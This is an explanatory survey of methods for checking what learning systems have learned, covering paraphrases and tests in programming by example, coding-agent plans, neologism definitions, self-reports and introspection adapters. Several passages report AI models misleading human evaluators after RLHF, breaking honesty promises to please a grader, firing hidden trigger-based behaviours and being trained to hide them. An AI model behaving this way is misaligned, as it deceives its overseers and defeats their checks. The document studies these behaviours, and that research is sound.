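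Even if software finds the suspicious feature, someone has to decide whether the network should use it. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a person sees an original picture next to an edited one and chooses whether to discard the edit or use it to correct the classifier. Most of the experiments replaced this person with a network trained on data without the artificial correlation, so they provide little evidence of how often a human would choose correctly. Still, judging one visible change at a time should be easier than deciding from a set of maps whether a whole network is ready for use.

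## Programs restated as tests and paraphrases

Some learners express the rule they have learned as a short computer program, which people can read, unlike the millions of numbers in a vision network. In programming by example, a person types a few results, such as surnames next to full names, and software searches for a program that produces them. Language models can also write programs from a sentence of instructions. The program is exactly what will run, so it is easy to restate faithfully. Whether people notice that it is wrong depends on how the software shows it to them.

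### One rule shown in three ways

Suppose a spreadsheet user wants a column of surnames. They type "Lopez" next to "Maria Lopez" and "Smith" next to "John Smith", and the software finds two programs that fit both examples.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Code | `name.split(" ")[-1]` | `name.split(" ", 1)[1]` |
| Paraphrase | Take the last word | Take everything after the first space |
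| Result for "Maria Lopez" | Lopez | Lopez |
| Result for "Anthony van Dyke" | Dyke | van Dyke |

The code leaves nothing out, but most spreadsheet users can't read it. When Microsoft let people see the program that its text-extraction tool had chosen, one expert user replied, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am" (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015, *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*). Programmers can make more use of code. In *Programming Not Only by Example* (2017), programmers could supply more examples or give feedback on parts of a program, and they preferred giving feedback on parts 66% of the time.

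Anyone can read the paraphrase, but it is easy to approve by mistake. "Take the last word" is roughly how most people would describe a surname, so the owner would probably accept Program A. To see the problem, they would have to think of a name like Anthony van Dyke on their own.

The software can find that name for the owner by running both programs on every name in the spreadsheet and looking for one on which they disagree. It then asks the owner whether the surname is "Dyke" or "van Dyke", so the owner only has to know the answer for one person. Either answer rules out a program, while a question about Maria Lopez couldn't separate the two because they agree on her surname. If one of the programs is right, the name it found is a counterexample to the other.

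An instruction can be ambiguous in the same way as a set of examples. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the request "Find the shared elements from two lists", which doesn't specify whether an element that occurs twice in both lists should appear twice in the answer. A single test with such an element is enough to specify this.

However, the software can compare only the programs on its list of candidates. If the owner answers "van Dyke", the software keeps Program B and has nothing left to compare it with. Program B then turns "Mary Ann Smith" into "Ann Smith". The software would have asked about Mary Ann Smith only if the candidates had also included a better program, such as one that starts at the first lower-case word and otherwise takes the last word. It also can't ask about a name that isn't in the spreadsheet, which matters if the owner later runs the program on another list.

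Real systems have many candidates and have to choose between possible questions. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, score a test t by how evenly it divides the candidate programs:

s(t) = min(passes, fails) / max(passes, fails),

where "passes" and "fails" are the numbers of programs that pass and fail the test. If eight programs split four and four, the score is 1, and either answer removes half of them. If seven pass and one fails, the score is 1/7, and approving the test removes only one program. If all eight pass, the score is 0. Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic User Interaction*, showed that finding the best questions is hard in general, and proposed a greedy method for choosing them.

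A question can also describe behaviour in words. In *Choose, Don't Label* (2026), people choose from a list of general behaviours instead of labelling single inputs. For the surnames, the list might include "keep a lower-case word before the last name" and "drop it". The researchers report that people answered more accurately this way and that the resulting programs were correct more often. One choice also settles how to handle many names, though a mistake would affect all of them.

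### How often people accept a wrong program

Mayer and colleagues compared paraphrases with questions by having 29 people extract data from a list of banks, a page of Amazon search results and a laboratory log. Each person did one task with a basic interface, one with paraphrases added and one with questions added. The paraphrases came from hand-written templates, which could shorten a clumsy description of the text between the start and end of line two to "extract the second line". People could click on part of a paraphrase to see alternatives. For each question, they chose which of two pieces of text to highlight, such as "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards", or chose neither.

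The researchers had chosen 31 error-prone values in the three files and counted how many each person's program extracted incorrectly. People made fewer errors with questions than with the basic interface (p = 0.01). They also made fewer with paraphrases, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The two aids did not differ significantly, and neither made people significantly slower.

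The clearest difference was in how many people used each aid. When the questions were available, 27 of the 29 people used them, but only 13 opened the paraphrases. Some paraphrases were also hard to understand. One correct program for extracting a list of authors was paraphrased as "extract everything between first whitespace and first occurrence of Dot after CamelCase", and the reader also had to know that the software counted "Wang" as CamelCase. Since more than half of the group never opened the paraphrases, the drop in errors may be partly due to chance. Mayer and colleagues suggest it happened simply because people spent longer looking at the screen.

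In *What It Wants Me To Say*, Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) tested paraphrases that people could edit. A spreadsheet user typed a request, a language model wrote code that the user never saw, and a separate rule-based program translated the code into numbered steps in plain English. The user could change a step and submit the list as a new request. In one example, a journalist wants the average length of each astronaut's missions, and the steps show that the code finds the number of missions by counting the letters "STS". That works for Space Shuttle flights but misses flights on the Russian Soyuz.

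Twelve people used this system, and another twelve used a version that gave general advice on phrasing requests. The tasks were to count New Orleans's Super Bowl wins, calculate average mission lengths and find houses that met three conditions. Everyone in both groups finished every task, so the study can't show whether the steps reduced false acceptance. The tables had only 20 to 30 rows, and people could spot many mistakes by looking at the results.

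The steps did help people see what had gone wrong. For the Super Bowl task, the language model often counted games played in New Orleans instead of games won by the city's team. One participant who had the steps recalled, "immediately, I saw that it picked from the 'Host City'". When a program checked only some of the three conditions for a house, people with the steps were more likely to recognise that it was partly right and build on it, while people without them more often abandoned it.

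Liu and colleagues also fed the steps back to the language model to see whether it would write an equivalent program. The new program gave the same output about 85% of the time. The steps came directly from the code, so most of the mismatches probably come from ambiguous wording, which a person could also misread.

Fakhoury and colleagues came closest to measuring false acceptance. They gave 15 programmers, most of them PhD students, three short programming problems. One was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For each problem, a language model supplied five programs, only one of them correct, and participants had to say which, if any, was right. They could run the programs and had up to 15 minutes. Each person used a different version of the assistant for each problem.

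| What the assistant asked first | Correct judgements | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 45 |
| Approve or reject two tests | 84% | 28 |
| Supply the right output for two tests | 64% | 30 |

People were wrong 60% of the time without tests and 16% of the time when they approved or rejected tests. These rates are upper limits on false acceptance because they include people who wrongly said that no program was correct. The improvement to 64% was not statistically significant. Part of the gain came from having less to read, since correct answers to the tests removed one or two of the five programs. But guessing among the remaining three or four would succeed only 25% to 33% of the time, so the shorter list alone can't explain why people were right 84% of the time.

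One test shows how much the wording of a question matters. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the smallest missing number is 0. Everyone who saw the test with 0 as its answer approved it. When people had to supply the answer, half wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved the test if it had wrongly given 3. Showing both outputs, as with "Dyke" and "van Dyke", would at least alert people to the alternative.

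A wrong answer does lasting damage because the software then discards the correct program, so the researchers consider it essential to let people skip a test. They also ran a larger simulation in which the reference solution answered every question perfectly. Within five answers, the share of problems for which the top-ranked program was correct rose by about 46 percentage points. Real users would probably gain less, since they can make mistakes, as the people who wrote 3 did.

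### Plans that coding agents show before they act

Coding agents are language models that edit files and run commands to complete a software task. Many can now present a plan before they start, so the user can correct a misunderstanding before it turns into code. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), the user approves a record of product decisions, a specification, a plan and a list of tasks, in that order, before the agent begins. Each approval is a round of teach-back if the user reads the document.

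In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) watched 24 people use a spreadsheet agent with and without such a plan. The planning version asked clarifying questions, then listed up to seven one-sentence steps and waited for the user to press a button. People answered 88 of its 99 questions. Only 10 of the 24 changed the first plan they saw, and only two edited it directly, though 14 praised the option to do so. On average, each person stated 4.1 requirements in reply to questions and 0.7 after seeing a plan.

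Mayer and colleagues similarly found that people answer a question put to them but seldom inspect a description they could just accept. Kumar and colleagues planted no mistakes in the plans, so some people may have left a plan alone because it was good, especially after their answers had shaped it. People who used the plans made fewer changes to the spreadsheet afterwards, but the finished spreadsheets were much the same with and without planning.

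People can read a plan and still misjudge it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. Taking part in the planning and execution helped people fix flawed plans and could improve results, but it didn't help them judge when to trust the agent. The researchers think this may be because wrong plans looked plausible. Some people made a plan worse by editing it. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, so plans from current agents should contain fewer mistakes, though the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

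A plan can also leave out what the user most needs to check. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared what agents worked out before coding with what they needed to know. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, covered 79.7% of the information on where to make a change, 64.5% on how to make it, and 41.6% on its constraints and how to test it. Two other agents covered less but showed the same pattern. In the surname example, such a plan would identify the right column but might not cover names with three words. A developer quoted in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said that giving an agent a high-level plan results in high-level code.

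*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined plans saved in open-source projects and recommends that every plan cover the steps, the files affected and how to test the result. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes a developer who wrote a "change contract" listing the files an agent could change and what it "must not touch". Other developers had two models plan the same task and looked for differences. This uses disagreement in the same way as the question about Anthony van Dyke, but it would miss a wrong assumption that both models made.

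Even a careful reader of plans and code can miss what an agent does along the way, such as deleting data or opening a file of passwords. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about this. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, perhaps because they used agents more heavily. The developers were reporting their own behavior, and clinicians who did the same greatly overstated how often they used teach-back, so the true share could well be higher.

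### When training rewards approval

The learners described so far in this section did not learn from the user's reaction to their restatements. The rule-based translator that Liu and colleagues built produces the same steps for a program whether or not people like them. A language model trained on users' approval of its paraphrases might instead learn to write ones like "Extracts the surname", which almost everyone would approve but which fits Program A and Program B equally well.

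*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that training for approval can make mistakes harder to catch. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually starts with people rating a model's outputs. A second network learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the model towards outputs with higher predicted ratings. The researchers tested models on two tasks, before and after this training.

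In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, with the model arguing for one of them. The researchers trained one version of the model on ratings of such arguments and another on general preferences between chatbot replies. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. There were too few human ratings of programs to train on, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because they had noticed that people usually wrote two or three simple tests.

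| Task and training | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the models barely more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often. After training, people in the reading task accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs, so neither group had become careless.

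For the programs, the detection rate fell from about 70% to 52%. If a fifth of all programs were wrong and people approved every correct one, wrong programs would rise from about 7% to 11% of those approved.

Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests and were harder to read. In the reading task, the trained models made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less.

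When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models' mistakes misled people far less, so the problem came from what the training rewarded. A designer could apply this to paraphrases by rewarding a model when its description lets someone predict the program's output on new inputs, whether or not the user approves of the description. The experiments used small models, and nobody in them checked a description of a learned rule, so they don't show how large the effect would be for teach-back.

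Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a related change in larger models. They asked whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it expects its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, to reward. These usually coincide, so researchers can't tell from ordinary behaviour which one the model is following. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task, and another copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards honesty. In effect, this is a counterfactual edit to what the model has learned about its grader.

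Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Training a model to cheat also seems to strengthen its tendency to follow the grader's preference. They measured an average shift towards that preference of 86 percentage points in versions of gpt-oss-120b that other people had trained to cheat on tests, and 33 in the original model.

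A teacher who watched only the late version that expected a reward for honesty would see it keep its promise nine times out of ten and might conclude that it had learned to be honest. Asking the model might not reveal whether it had learned honesty or was seeking the reward. Højmark and colleagues quote a model that recognised a similar choice as a test and reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. They put the information about the grader in training documents instead of the prompt partly to make such answers less likely.

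## A language model that defines a word it has learned

A model's account of what it has learned needs to be tested, because a plausible account may have little to do with the model's behaviour. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes one such test. The researchers used examples to teach a model a new word and asked it what the word meant. They then gave the model its own definition to see whether the definition produced the same behaviour as the word.

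### One new word in an unchanged model

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, a list of numbers that the rest of the network works with. Hewitt and colleagues added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google. They started the new word's vector as a copy of the vector for an ordinary word, "single" or "accurate", and trained only the new vector. Everything the model learned from the examples therefore had to be in one short list of numbers, whereas fine-tuning usually spreads what a model learns over many of the network's weights. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025), a follow-up, used Mistral 7B, in which the list has 4,096 numbers.

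A stronger language model wrote the examples for seven behaviours. For flattery, it answered 700 everyday questions with an instruction to flatter the user as much as possible. The researchers then replaced this instruction with "Give me a ___ answer", putting the new word in the gap, so Gemma's training data contained flattering answers but no explanation of the word. Each example also included an ordinary answer for contrast.

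Let r(y) be the amount by which training has raised the log probability of an answer y. In the form that Park and colleagues give, training minimises

−log σ(β[r(example) − r(ordinary)]) − log σ(β r(example)),

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly differences count. The first term rewards the vector for making the example answer more likely relative to the ordinary one. The second rewards it for making the example answer more likely in itself. Nothing in the formula mentions flattery, so the vector can pick up any difference between the two sets of answers.

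People can't read the vector directly, and the existing words with the nearest vectors are an unreliable guide to its meaning. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that for similar trained vectors, the nearest words are gibberish and lose all of the vectors' benefit when put back into the model. The nearest words can also be readable but wrong. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) describes trained vectors that solve one task almost as well as the best available, while their nearest text defines a different or even contradictory task. Hewitt and colleagues therefore asked Gemma to explain the word.

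### Putting the definition back

They asked Gemma twelve questions, including requests for synonyms, for a description of such answers and for an instruction that would cause the behaviour. They also wrote the opening words of each reply to keep Gemma on the question. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the replies into a single instruction, so the final definition comes partly from Gemini. For comparison, Gemini also used Gemma's replies to similar questions without the new word.

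Plug-in evaluation then replaces the new word in a prompt with this definition. Gemma answers 100 questions that were not in the training set, and the researchers measure how far its behaviour has moved from the ordinary level towards the level in the examples:

score = (result − ordinary level) / (level in examples − ordinary level).

For short answers, Gemma ordinarily wrote 787.1 words on average, and the examples averaged 90.1, a gap of 697.0. With the new word, Gemma averaged 54.0 words, for a score of (787.1 − 54.0) / 697.0, or 105%. The definition included a request for "exceptionally concise and direct" responses. When the definition replaced the new word, Gemma averaged 22.6 words, for a score of 110%.

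The researchers also tested single-word synonyms by asking for "a precise answer" or "an identical answer". The table gives the scores for all seven behaviours. Software counted words and sentences, and Gemini-2.5-Pro rated flattery, refusals and wrong answers from 1 to 10.

| Behaviour in the examples | New word | Definition | Best synonym tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | "voluminous", 24% |
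| Short answers | 105% | 110% | "identical", 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | "statement", 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | "single", 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | "unparalleled", 33% |
| Refusals with an excuse | 95% | 76% | "nonfunctional", 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | "tiny", 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new word's score is a better benchmark than 100% for judging a definition as a restatement, because it reflects what Gemma learned rather than what the examples were meant to teach. By this standard, the definition for long answers did well, scoring 39% compared with the new word's 36%.

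A score above 100% is not better than a score of 100%. The definition for short answers scored five points higher than the new word, but it produced much shorter answers. Someone who relied on the definition would expect about 23 words from the new word and get 54.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) applies a similar test to a model that finds objects in images, and shows why the test needs a control. Researchers trained a few vectors, had the model describe the objects with those vectors in place, and turned the descriptions into a written prompt. This prompt scored 12.5 out of 100 on object detection, and a handwritten one scored 11.3. But the same procedure without the trained vectors scored 12.2, so most of the gain came from asking for descriptions. For Gemma, the equivalent control would be an instruction condensed from replies it gives without the new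 word.

### Where the definitions failed

The worst score came from the word that made Gemma say "like" as often as possible. Asked for synonyms, Gemma offered "solitary", "lone" and "isolated", and it described such answers as focusing on individual elements. These descriptions were unrelated to saying "like", but Gemma's replies were full of the word. One included the phrase "like, super enthusiastic and a little bit goofy". Gemini's definition mentions "like" among several irrelevant instructions, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini included it because Gemma used the word so often in its replies.

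Something similar happened with flattery. The researchers asked Gemma three times to describe flattering answers. It called them almost robotic once and clever and playful twice, while telling the questioner that theirs was "a fantastic and insightful inquiry". Every question ended with a request for the kind of answer the new word stood for, so the replies demonstrated such answers as well as describing them. A teacher would probably have learned more from how Gemma replied than from what it wrote about the word.

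The definition for wrong answers had the opposite problem of scoring too well. The examples came from an instruction to give a "factually wrong, fatally flawed, or otherwise incorrect answer", whereas the definition was mostly a request for randomly chosen words, strings of characters and incomplete sentences. Gibberish is not a correct answer, so the rating was 9.3, compared with 7.8 for the new word and 7.6 for the examples. But a person who read the definition would expect gibberish and be badly prepared for a fluent answer with a false date in it.

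The definition for refusals called for a "rigid, detached, and highly procedural persona", truncated phrases and odd symbols. It contained no plain instruction to refuse or make an excuse, yet it closed 76% of the gap.

Some synonyms seem to come from the word that supplied the starting vector. "Solitary" and "lone" are close to "single", the starting word for "like", and "exact" and "precise" are close to "accurate", the starting word for short answers. In one reply about single-sentence answers, Gemma gave an example of an "accurate" answer, though the researchers hadn't asked for one. Similarly, when the object-detection researchers asked their model directly about a trained vector, it usually described the blank space from which training had started.

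Models can also invent details. *Concept Tokens* (2026) describes words trained on written definitions instead of examples of behaviour. A word for the Eiffel Tower worked well because the model had already learned about the tower. With a word for a fictional tower in Montevideo, the model kept the general idea but often made up names, dates and heights that contradicted the text used to train the word.

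### Machine-only synonyms

In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for ten synonyms. Gemma wrongly explained that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and included "lack" in its list. That synonym shortened Gemma's answers, even though it had looked like a failure. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer" to other questions, a recipe for tiramisu became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the one-sentence length of the training examples.

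Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that produces the behaviour in the model even though people see no connection between the two. The word also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Not every odd word has this effect, since asking Gemma for "a record answer" left the length almost unchanged, at 42.8 sentences.

The connection may be less mysterious than it seems. Papernotes' *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, a summary of the paper's later version, reports that GPT-5 also gave shorter answers when asked for "lack" answers and occasionally mentioned the word "laconic", so it may have read "lack" as a misspelling of "laconic". The researchers also decided for themselves which synonyms would look odd to people. They count "unrivaled" as an odd synonym for flattery, but a person could plausibly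 connect it with praise.

Other researchers have found whole prompts that work in this way. Melamed and McCabe (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, replaced ordinary prompts with ones that people can't understand but that make models behave similarly. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for readable prompts that seemed unrelated to the task. One aim was to make a model choose the first option in every multiple-choice question. On one set of questions, Llama-3.2-1B did so 35.2% of the time when told to "Always pick the first answer" and 81.5% with the prompts from the search. A reader might guess the purpose of some of these prompts, because the search favoured themes of coming first. Plain commands also worked much better for some other aims. A command to answer with a prime number worked on Qwen3.5-27B 65.7% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the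 unrelated prompts.

### Steering the model and informing a person

A restatement can steer the model, by producing the learned behaviour when someone gives it back, and it can help a person work out what the model learned. "Lack" steers Gemma towards short answers but gives a person almost no idea what the model learned. Anyone would understand "lengthy", which Gemma offered as a synonym for the word trained on long answers, but asking for "a lengthy answer" closed only 13% of the gap. The definition for single-sentence answers does both, since it specifies a "single, complete sentence" and scores 98%.

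Plug-in evaluation tests only whether a restatement steers the model. The same model writes the definition and interprets it, so an unusual association can affect both steps and cancel out, much as people can read their own illegible notes. A set of machine-only synonyms could score 100% without helping a teacher find any mistakes, which would make f zero in the formula for false acceptance.

A second model isn't a safe substitute for a human reader. "Lack" also worked on Gemini, and Melamed and McCabe's unintelligible prompts transferred between models, although those of Batorski and colleagues mostly did not. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models asked to predict another model's behaviour from an explanation can bypass the explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines a related method that also relies on a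 machine reader. One copy of a model describes an internal state in English, and another rebuilds the state from the description.

To find out whether definitions inform people, researchers would have to ask them to predict what the model will do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a suitable design, in which people predict a model's behaviour before and after they see its explanation. For the new words, participants could read a question and two answers, then pick the one Gemma wrote with the new word in the prompt. Separate groups would be better than a before-and-after test, because people may improve with practice. One group could see the definition, another the best synonym, a third a few sample answers and a fourth nothing. The sample answers matter because Gemma's replies about "like" and flattery were more revealing as examples than as descriptions.

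This would measure understanding but not the detection rate. To measure that, the researchers would have to train some words on faulty examples. For example, the target could be short answers, but the examples for half of the words would also leave out every safety warning. Participants would know the target, read each definition and accept or reject the word. The share of faulty words they rejected for the right reason would combine f and d, and an independent check of which definitions mentioned the missing warnings would separate the two. The share of sound words they rejected would give the false alarm rate. Participants should first describe in their own words what they expect the model to do, because asking about warnings would reveal the fault.

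Such a study would probably rank the definitions differently from the table. People who read the definition for refusals would expect truncated phrases and strange symbols, so they might well fail to recognise a polite excuse, even though the definition scored 76%.

### What a definition can leave out

The missing safety warnings would be a side effect, something the examples have in common apart from the intended behaviour. The word that led to "lack" had a mild side effect. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the research, reports that both that word and "lack" made Gemma's tone terse, while asking for a "single-sentence" answer did not. The plain description was therefore easier to understand but less complete, because it left out the tone, which a count of sentences doesn't measure.

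Familiar words make it easy to miss differences between a model's concept and a person's. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that when researchers give a model's concept an ordinary human name, they tend to assume it matches their own. Hewitt and colleagues prefer a new label, which reminds people that the two may differ. For example, someone who reads "concise" in a model's definition will probably assume their own sense of the word, in which a concise answer still includes the warning about a dangerous dose.

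One remedy is to measure more than the intended behaviour. Park and colleagues counted the words in each answer and had a language model rate its accuracy and relevance. Their word for short answers cut the average answer from 303.1 words to 53.0, and the median quality rating was 9 out of 10 with or without it. This check would probably catch a word that made answers short and useless, but it might miss a more specific side effect. Such side effects can be substantial. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that in fine-tuned models, prompts that mentioned only one trained behaviour also brought out an unmentioned one in about 45% to 56% of responses.

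Descriptions can sometimes reveal a side effect of training. In *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024) trained vectors that prompt a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, certain words, such as "outside", happened to go with particular answers. The researchers then asked the model which features the task used, inserting its internal representations of the vectors into the prompt. The model's predictions tended to lean towards the associated answer when the description contained one of these words, but showed no lean on average when it didn't. Because the researchers counted words from a list of known biases, the result doesn't show that a person would have noticed the biases.

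A definition can also leave out a condition. Suppose a new word makes answers short except when the question is about medicine, and the definition only asks for short answers. If 1% of possible questions are medical, a random set of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing none. Even if the set contained two, and Gemma answered those in its usual 787 words and the other 98 in 54, the average would rise only to about 69 words, and the new word's score would fall only from 105% to 103%.

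Hewitt and colleagues found that a new word's effect can depend on how the request is worded. They had trained each word with one phrase, "Give me a ___ answer". Across five of the words, the average score was 101% with that phrase but 75% with differently worded requests. Training on more phrasings largely removed the difference. A definition tested only with the original phrase could match the new word perfectly, but the test would not show that the behaviour weakens with other wordings.

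## Fine-tuned language models that report their own behaviour

Hewitt and colleagues taught a model one new word and left the rest of the model unchanged. Developers more often fine-tune a model, which can teach it habits they never intended. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model can sometimes name its new behaviour even though nothing in its training data describes it. For example, if a developer fine-tunes a model on conversations in which it always recommends the cheapest house, the model might say, when asked about its habits, that it chooses the cheapest option.

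Fine-tuned models' ability to report their own behaviour is unreliable. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) cites later work that found this ability severely limited when the behaviour appeared only after a trigger, such as a particular word or topic in the prompt. In *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuned models of three sizes correctly answered fewer than 10% of general questions about their behaviour, and the larger models did no better than the smaller ones.

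### Describing itself or describing AI assistants

A correct self-description doesn't prove self-knowledge, because AI assistants share many habits and a model can be right by describing a typical assistant. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested for this in *Strangers to Themselves*, using nine evaluations of behaviour and nine models. They ran three of the models both with and without reasoning.

One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user pushed back, in each of many academic subjects. The model then predicted its own rate for each subject. Blandfort and Pawar scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. They also asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour. If a model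 has special knowledge of itself, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour best.

The table gives the average correlation with a model's measured behaviour.

| What the models saw | Its answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

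The model's answers about itself did worst in both rows, though the gap between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance. The last column averages several models' answers, which cancels some of their errors and gives it an advantage. A fairer comparison checks one model's answers against other models' behaviour. After seeing the test questions, a model gave answers that correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models.

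In some evaluations there was little for a model to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in behaviour was specific to one model as

1 − (r/c)²,

where r is the correlation between that model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The result was about 4% for which subjects a model finds hard, so a poor self-report there means little. It was as high as 97% for whether a model follows company policy while carrying out a task. Poor self-reports mean more there, although the models saw only the opening of each task and had to guess how the rest would go.

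The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that, on evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A developer reassured by "I would not do that" may therefore be relying on a flattering guess about AI assistants in general.

These results limit what Betley and colleagues found but don't contradict it. Fine-tuning on one distinctive habit gives a model an unusual trait that is easy to name, whereas Blandfort and Pawar mostly asked how the rate of a behaviour differed between situations. After they allowed for how other models behaved, a model's answers about the exact questions still had a weak partial correlation (0.12) with its behaviour. That could be self-knowledge, or the model may have read the questions well.

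### Training an adapter to bring out the report

Several groups have tried to improve models' self-reports by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can attach to a model and later remove. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) developed the basic method in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*.

The researchers start with one base model and a long list of behaviours, such as bringing up basketball. For each behaviour, a language model writes example conversations, and the researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on them. This gives them thousands of copies, each with a known description. They then freeze the copies and train a single adapter. At each step, they attach it to some of the copies, ask "What topic were you trained on?" and adjust the adapter so that each copy becomes more likely to give its own correct description. Finally,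 they attach the adapter to a copy it has never been trained with and ask the same question.

The training loss is low when a copy with the adapter attached gives a high probability to each successive word of the correct description. Each word adds the negative natural logarithm of its probability to the loss, so a word with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 and a word with a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3. Because every copy gets the same question, the adapter can't achieve a low loss by learning one answer. It has to bring out a different answer from each copy, and the copies differ only in what fine-tuning changed.

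Goel and colleagues gave each copy a favourite topic that it mentioned only when the prompt began with a code containing three particular digits. They trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. For one of the models, Qwen3-4B, the average score was 1.21 without the adapter and 4.76 with it. Without access to the code, the adapter did about as well as a method that asked each copy 20 ordinary questions with the code included.

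Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to name the three-digit code instead of the topic, but these adapters got none of the 100 test copies right on any of five models, which is what random guessing would achieve. The researchers compare this to a program that prints "yes" only if the user enters a certain password, and stores the password in scrambled form. Anyone who reads the program can see that it might print "yes", but they can't work out the password. The researchers say this explanation is partly speculation.

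Each adapter also learned only one kind of report. An adapter trained to state the headline behind a set of news stories scored 4.22 on that task but 1.22 on the hidden topics. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the headlines. These two low scores are close to what the models achieved with no adapter.

### Models trained not to confess

Shenoy and colleagues tried to make the reports more general by training on larger models and more varied behaviours. Their copies included one that mentioned tidal pools in any context, one that introduced errors only when asked to fix spelling, and one that played down fire risks. They also added a second stage of training, in which the adapter described some copies it had not been trained with and a language model scored each description from 1 to 10 against the true one. Further training favoured descriptions that scored at least 7 over ones that scored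 at least two points lower. This second stage rewards accuracy, unlike training on a person's approval, which can teach a model to mislead.

They tested the adapter on AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in 2026. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly promoting a country's interests. The creators also trained every model not to admit its behaviour when questioned.

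A language model acting as investigator chats with each AuditBench model, uses an auditing tool the researchers supply, and lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 59% of investigations with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best of the earlier tools that examine a model's internal activity.

More fine-tuned copies would probably help, but each one takes time and computing power to make. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, create extra training cases by averaging the weights of two existing copies:

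new copy = λ × copy A + (1 − λ) × copy B,

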